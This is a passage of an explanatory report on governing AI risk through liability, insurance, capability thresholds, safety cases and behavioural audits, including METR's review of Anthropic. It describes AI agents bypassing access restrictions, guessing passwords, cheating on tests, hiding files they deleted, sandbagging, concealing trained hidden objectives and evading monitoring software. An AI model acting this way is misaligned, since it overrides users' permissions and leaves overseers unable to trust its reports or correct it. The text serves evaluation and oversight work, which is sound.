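Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $50 billion can lose $50 billion at most, whether its model does $60 billion of harm or $10 trillion. In the magazine Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm could be greater.

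Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting the missing money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts normally award these damages, on top of compensation, to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would use them to charge a developer for a catastrophe that its conduct could have caused but did not.

Suppose the coding agent gets round a restriction at an electricity company and causes a local blackout that does $10 million of damage. Experts persuade the court that the same behaviour had a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing down much of the national grid, at a cost of $1 trillion. The punitive damages would be

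$1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million

and the developer would pay $110 million in all. To see why the sum makes sense, imagine 10,000 such accidents. On average one of them becomes the catastrophe, which nobody can pay for. But 10,000 payments of $100 million come to $1 trillion, so developers as a group face the full cost in instalments. Each has a reason to spend up to about $110 million to avoid one such accident, when compensation alone would justify only $10 million.

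Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, pairs punitive damages with strict liability, so that claimants wouldn't have to prove negligence. *Your AI Breaks It?*, also by Weil, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where people pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. The punitive damages would require a change in American law. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the blackout case is ten times compensation. An earlier ruling might help justify such an award, because it allowed courts to consider the harm that a defendant's scheme could have done.

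One objection is that the 1 in 10,000 is a guess. At 1 in 1,000 the punitive damages would be $1 billion, and at 1 in a million they would be $1 million. Experts could reasonably disagree by that much, because nobody has a record of near-catastrophes to count. Defenders can reply that regulators also guess when they decide which models to regulate, and that charging nothing treats the risk as zero. This reply is a good reason to use some estimate, but a much weaker reason to think a jury could settle on a figure that developers could predict. If they can't predict the penalty, it won't help them much in deciding how much to spend on safety.

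Developers also pay damages only after harm occurs, so if the first serious accident is a catastrophe, they won't have paid for a smaller one beforehand. Even when there are smaller accidents, developers may learn to prevent only those. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could lead companies to eliminate "warning shots" without doing much about catastrophic risk. For example, the developer could block the coding agent from power companies' billing systems, which would prevent the $10 million accident but not stop the agent from guessing passwords elsewhere. Weil proposes higher damages for accidents that companies can best prevent by measures that also reduce catastrophic risk. A court would then have to estimate how much those measures reduce catastrophic risk, as well as the probability of a catastrophe.

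A start-up with $20 million can't pay $110 million in damages. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version in which the required cover rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. Nuclear power is a precedent. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, which together provide about $16 billion. In return, Congress capped their liability, so the public would bear the losses above the cap in the very worst accidents.

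Critics of relying on liability include Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. Liability has the advantage of making developers look for precautions no regulator has thought of. But it works best for risks that cause small accidents before large ones, whereas a regulator can act before any accident.

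### How insurers price AI, and when they refuse

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies that use coding agents, 2 percent of them make a claim each year, and the average claim is $300,000. The expected loss is $6,000 per company, and the insurer might charge each one $9,000 to also cover its expenses, profit and the chance of a bad year.

An insurer has to estimate the 2 percent from past claims. If it has seen five claims in 500 company-years, its best estimate is 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent. This sevenfold range assumes that the agents stayed the same. If most of the claims came from version 4.1 and customers now use version 4.2, the estimate is even less certain.

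A larger difficulty is that many customers run the same model. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year and will rarely receive more than 30. But if one faulty update makes every agent delete files in the same week, all 1,000 companies may claim at once. The insurer would owe $300 million after collecting $9 million in premiums. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake. More claims data would help insurers set a more accurate price but wouldn't remove the risk of simultaneous claims.

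Insurers have begun to adopt AI exclusions, which vary in breadth. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest of these removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any use of AI.

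If the heating company's policy contained Verisk's broadest exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay for the tenant's burns. Without an AI exclusion, the policy might well cover them, because a general liability policy pays for bodily injury and may not mention AI. Insurers dislike this unintended cover because they never charged for it. They had the same problem with cyberattacks and eventually wrote separate policies for them.

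Insurers also sell separate policies for AI, usually requiring someone to examine the system first. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI products since 2018 and reviews how they were built and tested before covering them. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. It assesses a model first, and its policy can pay out if the model later performs much worse than it did in the assessment. AIUC ties its cover to tests under AIUC-1.

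These policies mainly suit companies that sell or use a particular AI product. Frontier developers need far more cover. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one source put the figure much lower. A month earlier Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Both companies had considered setting aside investors' money for future claims. A developer that insures itself still has a reason to be careful, but it has no outside insurer to insist on an examination.

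### What courts and insurers need to know about the model

Most of the tenant's difficulties concern evidence. Courts already have rules on careless design and shared fault, and those rules could cover a scalding caused by a coding agent with little change. But experts on each side would still argue about how often version 4.1 bypasses restrictions and whether a feasible change would have stopped it.

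These questions are in some ways easier to answer after an accident than before one. The logs record a real failure, so nobody has to guess whether the agent is capable of it. Experts can also reconstruct the situation in which it happened, instead of sampling everything that customers might ask. But they need the same version of the model, with the same instructions and tools. A developer that has retired version 4.1 may no longer have a working copy, so a claimant should ask the court early on to order the developer to keep one. The agent may also recognise the reconstruction as a test and not open the folder it opened last time.

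How much of this evidence a court needs depends on the rule. It needs the least under strict liability, because the tenant could win with the logs and the medical records. It needs the most for Weil's punitive damages, because it has to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. A legislature could therefore adopt the strict liability part of Weil's proposal now and postpone the punitive formula until someone can defend the probabilities.

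In the 1890s American fire insurers helped fund the laboratory that became UL because electrical equipment was a new and poorly understood cause of fires. Existing principles of liability already covered a burnt house, but insurers had to find out which wires overheated. An insurer that covered several hundred coding agents could similarly record each agent's bypass rate in tests and compare it with later claims. If agents with high rates produced no more claims than the others, the insurer would have good reason to stop paying for that test.

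## Capability thresholds and safety cases

A test score has consequences only if someone acts on it. An insurer can charge more to cover agents with bad scores. A developer can announce, before a test, what it will do if a model's score reaches a certain threshold. Developers publish these promises in safety frameworks, which also set out the risks they test for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026.

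### From a harm to a duty

Most of these thresholds concern capability, which is what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, as opposed to what it tends to do. Suppose the coding agent's developer worries that criminals will use the agent to break into companies' networks. It could turn that worry into a binding test in six steps:

1. The developer describes the harm precisely. "Cyberattacks" is too vague to test. "A person with no training in security uses the agent to break into the network of a company with fifty employees" names the attacker and the target.
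2. Engineers choose tasks that stand for the harm. They can't attack real companies, so they build 40 practice networks with weaknesses that small companies often have.
3. Testers try to bring out the most the agent can do, which they call elicitation. They improve its instructions, give it hacking tools and let it try repeatedly.
4. They count the successes. The agent breaks into 6 of the 40 networks.
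5. They compare the score with a threshold that the developer fixed before anyone saw the results, such as 10 of 40.
6. If the score reaches the threshold, a duty follows. The developer might have promised to sell the agent only to customers whose identity it has checked.

Breaking into practice networks is a rough substitute for causing real harm. Nobody watches these networks for intruders, which makes them easier to break into than real ones, but they also lack careless employees who would click on a bad link, which makes them harder. The threshold of 10 is a judgement, since nobody has shown that crime rises once an agent can break into a quarter of such networks. Fixing the number in advance is still worthwhile. Without a stated expectation to compare against, the Maryland State Police could call their DNA software's errors "as expected".

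Developers often define thresholds in words rather than numbers. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. If a model reaches it, Anthropic must maintain protections that include filters on the model's conversations and security for its weights. Outsiders can check whether the filters exist, but Anthropic decides what evidence would show that a model "significantly" helps.

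### What a failed attempt shows

The agent broke into six practice networks, but its 34 failures are less informative. The agent may have lacked the skill, refused or deliberately held back, or the testers may have written poor instructions, left out a useful tool or stopped too early. The score is therefore a lower bound on the agent's ability, and anyone seeking reassurance needs an upper bound.

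A test can miss an ability by chance. Suppose an AI agent can break into a certain network in 2 percent of attempts. A tester who lets it try once has a 98 percent chance of seeing it fail. A criminal who lets it try 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent, of getting in at least once. Testers can reduce the risk of missing the ability by repeating the test. If the agent fails 150 times in a row, they can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below about 2 percent, but only with the instructions and tools they gave it.

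Testers have several ways to get closer to an upper bound on a model's capabilities. They can ask the developer for a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a network may still know how to. A criminal might talk the released model out of refusing, or steal its weights and train the refusals away. Testers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on similar tasks, which can bring out skills that no instruction did and may overcome deliberate underperformance. Finally, they can use more computing power to let the model work longer, make more attempts or run as several cooperating copies.

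Elicitation costs money, and a developer that does it badly gets a lower score and may avoid the duty that a higher score would trigger. Anthropic's first policy mentioned spending 1 percent of computing power on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer between a model and a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these numbers with more general requirements, such as matching the effort it expected from attackers. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. Both points are reasonable, but an outsider can check whether a company spent 1 percent of its computing power much more easily than whether it matched the effort expected from attackers.

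When the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using another AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped establish that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also caught GPT-5 cheating in many cases, so a success can be misleading too. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be trusted, which made METR more confident in them, although METR was then relying partly on OpenAI's honesty.

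### A safety case for the coding agent

Whether the agent is safe to sell depends on its hacking score, the filters, who the customers are and what the developer monitors. A safety case combines these factors in one argument. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, and gives evidence for each one.

In the simplest safety cases, the developer argues that a model is unable to cause a particular harm. This argument stops working as models become more capable. Anthropic expects a safety case for sabotage by its own models to rely heavily on their limited capability at first. It expects later safety cases to also need restrictions on what the models can access, monitoring, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive people.

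Since testing can't prove that the coding agent always stops at access restrictions, its developer would have to argue for a rate. It might claim that version 4.2, sold with the freezing software switched on, gets past a restriction without asking in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases:

1. An access restriction is a permission, password or block that the customer's system enforces. A comment asking people not to edit a file doesn't count.
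2. Every command from the agent goes through the freezing software, so the agent can get past a restriction only if the software misses the attempt. Two outside engineers read the code and confirmed this.
3. The software misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. Testers fine-tuned a copy of the agent to try as hard as it could, and it succeeded once in 5,000 attempts.
4. Those 5,000 attempts cover the ways in which the agent could get past restrictions on customers' systems. *This is the weakest step.*
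5. The developer will repeat the tests before it changes the agent or the software.

The arithmetic holds, because one success in 5,000 puts the true rate below about 0.095 percent at 95 percent confidence. The case also improves on a simple count of how often the agent misbehaves, because it assumes that the agent tries to get past every restriction it meets. An agent that behaves well only in tests would still have to beat the software. This argument works only if the fine-tuned copy did its best to get past the restrictions.

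The weak step is the assumption that the testers thought of every way the agent could get into the folder. The agent might read the password in a nearby file and log in correctly on the first try. The customer's system would refuse nothing, so the freezing software would have no refusal to detect. If the testers staged only refused commands, another 50,000 attempts would make the estimate more precise without revealing this problem. The developer would do better to hire attackers to spend a month looking for other ways in.

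A written safety case lets the people who judge a developer challenge particular steps in its argument. But the developer writes the case, and may put more effort into persuading readers than into looking for flaws. METR has reviewed several such arguments from Anthropic. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined an argument that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6.

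In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. An updated version of METR's review adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, so METR was in a much better position than the public to find these faults.

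### Tests that wear out

The evidence in a safety case can lose its value even if the model stays the same. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, used to be a standard test for coding models. A model solves a problem if its repair passes a set of automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create the test, said the test had lost its value. Epoch AI, a research group, reports two reasons in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

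These faults distort scores in opposite directions. Suppose models have seen the answers to 100 of the 500 problems, and the checks on another 50 reject correct repairs. A mediocre model could then score 20 percent from memory, while a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers could not get above 90 percent. A model that passes one of the faulty checks may have remembered the official repair. A higher score near the top of the scale might therefore reflect a better memory.

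A developer whose duty depended on this test could face the duty too early because of the leaked answers, or too late because of the faulty checks.

Tests also can't measure much improvement once they become too easy. If the coding agent breaks into 39 of 40 practice networks, the next version can break into only one more, however much better it is. By August 2026 this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

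Testers can write harder tasks and keep them secret, but a score on the new test can't be compared with a threshold set for the old one. Partly for this reason, Anthropic decided in 2024 not to name its tests in advance. Its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve them beforehand was impractical. Instead, the company had to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This avoids tying a duty to an obsolete test, but it also gives the company more room to choose its evidence after seeing the results.

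Researchers can also combine many tests into an index, so that they can follow progress as individual tests stop being informative. A threshold can then refer to how fast the index rises.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has a threshold of this kind for automated research and development (R&D), meant to catch the point at which AI starts to speed up its own improvement dramatically. Under Version 3.4, a company of AI researchers who could be replaced entirely by models at a competitive cost would meet it. So would a "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic has to "observe or expect" that:

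- its models' overall capabilities are improving at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help;
- automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

At twice the rate, one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. Anthropic gives the example of a developer that normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency with which it uses that power each year, for a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

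In a risk report published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR was already examining the question inside the company.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the information Anthropic shared included measures of the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark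 scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get access to them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times.

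The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A threshold of 2 falls inside both ranges, so the index alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

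The result also depends on the period used for comparison. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If they had risen by 13 points a year during an earlier period, the ratio to that rate would be only about 1.5. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, and Brinsa notes that a relatively slow period before late 2025 may have exaggerated the increase.

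METR's judgement was that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, though it was substantially uncertain about this. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that also speeds up progress. Tadepalli uses a model in which

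software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If labour and computing power both quadruple, progress becomes four times as fast, but the extra labour alone would make it only about 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below half after accounting for the growth in computing power. That share might still be "substantial" under Anthropic's policy, which sets no percentage.

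Few outsiders can resolve such disputes, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

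Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety framework, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The reason for secrecy is plausible, since information on how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But the secrecy also means that the public has to trust METR. Some facts support that trust. METR was free to disclose the redactions and refused payment. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. However, METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

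### The August report and the declared threshold

Alongside the assessment, METR reviewed what Anthropic had written in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models that existed in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR had read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less confident than in the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two"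 would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but the difference matters when a threshold is set at 2, much as a small accounting error matters when it turns a loss into a profit.

In early November, Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

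The policy covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects, so the declaration counts in both cases. METR's report may have influenced the declaration, but the company had already warned investors that it was close. Anthropic also made the declaration in a filing that investors rely on. American securities law lets investors sue over misleading statements in such filings, whereas a voluntary safety framework carries no comparable penalty.

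### Developers who write their own thresholds

Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it in April and July 2026, and decided when it had been met. The July revision clarified that steady overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic's reason was that progress might then continue at the same pace.

Anthropic had made larger changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model only if its capabilities were well below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Earlier versions also included a lower threshold for AI research, at which a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February version removed that threshold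 and the implied promise to pause if the company couldn't keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund describe the result as Anthropic "grading its own homework".

Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone may only hand the lead to less careful competitors. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic itself thinks that third parties should eventually decide which safety arguments are good enough. Its defence supports rules for the whole industry more strongly than it supports letting each company judge itself in the meantime.

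Williams and Freund accept much of the defence. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and the old policy had an escape clause if competitors did not take similar precautions. They are also persuaded that a company has a strong reason to deny crossing a threshold if crossing it would force the company to stop, and that milder duties make it easier to be honest. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and began publishing regular risk reports.

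Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met its threshold, four months after revising it, gives this argument some support. But the declaration may have been easy to make because it required so little of the company. Anthropic's planned measures at the threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It does not have to stop training or selling models. If it significantly redacts a risk report on such models, it must get an outside review of the report, but its own leaders or trustees decide whether the redactions are significant.

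Thresholds have to change as tests stop being useful and researchers understand the risks better. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting a separate trust, and the company publishes a record of them. Outsiders can therefore see a revision, but they can't tell whether the company would have failed under the old rule.

The coding agent's developer could exploit this. If it promised fewer than 1 bypass in 1,000 cases and found 3 in its next tests, it could change the promise to fewer than 1 in 200 and be keeping it again without having improved the agent. If it had to publish each result against the limit in force when testing began, and apply a looser limit only to later versions, customers would at least see that version 4.2 had failed.

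## Testing how a model behaves

A tester should push the coding agent to try as hard as it can when testing whether it can guess a database password. To test whether it will guess one at work, the tester should give it an ordinary task and not mention passwords, because an agent that guesses a password on request is only following instructions.

A car's top speed is fixed, but how fast someone drives it depends on the road, the time of day and whether a police car is behind them. A model's tendencies also vary with the situation. The agent might bypass a restriction in none of its runs on one task and in 40 percent of them on another. People who test for tendencies, in what researchers call behavioural audits, therefore have to choose the situations carefully. They also have to define what counts as misbehaviour.

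### Written standards for behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a statement of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the company that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Under the Spec, agents should also stay within the scope of autonomy agreed with the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, rewritten in January 2026, contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains values and leaves Claude to apply them. It gives high priority to not undermining human oversight.

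An auditor can take a passage from such a document, build a situation where it applies, and check whether the model follows it. Suppose the coding agent's developer publishes the rule "the agent uses only the permissions that the user has given it". A user writes "do whatever it takes to get the page working by noon", and the agent logs in with a password it finds in a file. One auditor would call this a breach, and another would say the user gave permission. A more detailed rule could settle this case, but no developer can foresee every case. A document that relies on judgement covers more situations, but graders will disagree about it more often.

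The developer can also rewrite the standard, just as it can rewrite a capability threshold, and a model could follow a bad standard perfectly. A published standard is still much better than none, because without one, an outsider who sees the agent use the password can't tell whether its training failed or the developer intended this behavior.

### Scripted scenarios

The simplest behavioural test is a staged situation. Testers might copy the heating company's system, including the locked folder and the password in a nearby file, and ask the agent to speed up the web page. They repeat the task many times, because the agent may act differently each time, and count the runs in which it gets into the folder without asking.

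To count them, somebody has to read long records and decide what the agent did. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. In an example from peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, automated graders had marked some runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. The model's account of its work looked so honest that peralice at first suspected a bug in the graders, but closer inspection showed that the numbers the model claimed to have used differed from those in its code.

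Efroni proposes building tasks in which cheating leaves a trace that a program can detect. For the coding agent, testers could put a random number in the locked folder. If the number turns up in the agent's work, the agent has read the folder, whatever its final message says. The method makes the count more reliable, but only for the kinds of cheating that the testers prepared for.

Reported rates of cheating vary widely between studies. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports that NIST, the US government's standards institute, found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and had every record audited individually. When the models were given no instruction against cheating, 37.1 percent of the passes involved it.

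The figures differ partly because NIST's is a share of all logs and the other is a share of passes. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, so about 15 percent of all runs passed by cheating, which is still about fifty times NIST's figure. Differences in models and prompts may explain some of the rest, but the gap also depends on how much cheating is detected. NIST analysed old logs collected for other purposes, and it cautions that its figures are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, likewise treats the counts from its automated monitor as lower bounds.

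Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating overall, but not in every model. Under Kouremetis's strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. However, four models cheated more under stricter prompts. So a customer who forbids the coding agent to use other people's passwords can't assume that the rule will work.

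### AI auditors that converse with the model

Testers who write scripts mostly find the faults they had in mind. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests of known risks with monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which auditors look for failures.

The auditor can itself be an AI model, as in Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the agent gets round a permission when the user is in a hurry". An auditor model then plays the user, invents files and tools, and reads each reply before deciding what to try next. It can also return to an earlier point and take the conversation in another direction. A judge model scores the transcripts for traits such as deception, so that people can concentrate on the most worrying transcripts. In the first trial, Anthropic's researchers ran 111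 instructions on 14 models.

People still need to read the transcripts. In that trial, some models reported an employer to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. The researchers suspected that the models were responding to the outline of a familiar story about corruption. Someone who had seen only the number of reports might have concluded that these models had strict principles.

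The auditor's flexibility makes its results harder to compare. If it has a different conversation with version 4.2 of the coding agent than it had with version 4.1, a change in the score may come from the conversation rather than the agent. An auditor model may also share blind spots with the model it examines, especially if the same company trained both. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor in such cases. Having people regrade a random sample of its transcripts partly addresses the problem.

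### Examining internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can search these numbers for patterns associated with dishonesty or another trait. In one method, they collect activations from cases where they know whether the model's statement was true, and train a small program, called a probe, to distinguish true statements from false ones. They then apply the probe to new cases. Another method breaks the activations into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas, such as flattery or a locked door.

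These methods let an auditor investigate a model without relying on its answers. But a probe trained on staged lies may miss other kinds, as Goyal and colleagues found with their lie detectors. It may also have learned to detect something other than falsehood, such as geography if all the false statements in its training examples were about geography. An alarm from a probe therefore justifies examining the model more closely, but is weak grounds by itself for fining the developer.

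### Searching for planted faults

Auditors rarely know how many faults a real model has, so they can't tell how many they missed. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that avoided this problem by deliberately giving a model a known fault. Researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in the automated scorer that AI developers use in training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was trying to get high scores. The model also exploited other flaws that the documents described but that it hadn't been trained to exploit.

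Four teams had about three days to find out what was wrong with a model that had a hidden objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

This is encouraging, but with three successes in three attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The successful teams also had clues in the training data, which included the documents about the scorer's flaws. When a model picks up a fault by accident, its training data may contain no such documents.

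In July 2025, Anthropic reported giving AI agents the same problem. A single agent found the root cause in 13 percent of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent.

*AuditBench*, which followed in early 2026, has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and concealed opposition to AI regulation. The models were trained not to confess when asked. In tests, an AI auditor did best with tools that generated many different questions for the model. Tools for examining the model's internal activity sometimes helped, but some tools that worked well by themselves did not improve the auditor's results. The auditor also had more success when the model had learned the behaviour from documents than from examples of it.

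In the 2025 experiment, the team that could only ask questions failed, but asking questions worked best on *AuditBench*. Perhaps training data helped the three successful teams more than the model's internals did. The results also come from different models, faults and auditors, so they don't establish how much either kind of access would help in auditing a frontier model. The auditors in all these experiments knew there was something to find. An auditor of the coding agent would not know that, and might stop too early.

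### The Gray Swan tracker

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how models behave in its tests. It includes a benchmark of "reward hacking", which means cheating on a task to complete it or score well. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and kept the test items private so that they would not leak into training data. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

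In one scenario described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google, cheated most, in 62.8 percent.

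A regulator can learn from these results because the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be luck, and every model was tested on the same scenarios, which the developers did not choose. The regulator could reasonably ask Google why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated so often and what its customers use it for.

Smaller differences are less reliable. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, about as wide as it would be with only 140 independent runs. An average also doesn't show where the cheating happened. A model would score 4 percent whether it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. A regulator could deal with the first kind of model by banning one use of it, but that would do little about the second.

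The ranking also depends on which scenarios a benchmark uses. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's benchmark, but on an unfinished benchmark that peralice helped run, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. A good score for cheating also does not guarantee a good score for other faults. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read.

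The rate of cheating in real use could be lower or higher than 0.8 percent, so a million tasks would not necessarily produce 8,000 cases. Most real tasks probably offer fewer opportunities to cheat than scenarios written to look for it, which would lower the rate. But customers also run agents in groups, which could raise it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The concern extends beyond the laboratory, since roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages before the breach of Hugging Face.

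Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private tests to AI developers and is working on further benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. This creates a milder form of the conflict of interest that financial auditors have with their clients.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose testers run the coding agent 3,000 times and it never bypasses a restriction. If its true rate of bypasses were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean record would be

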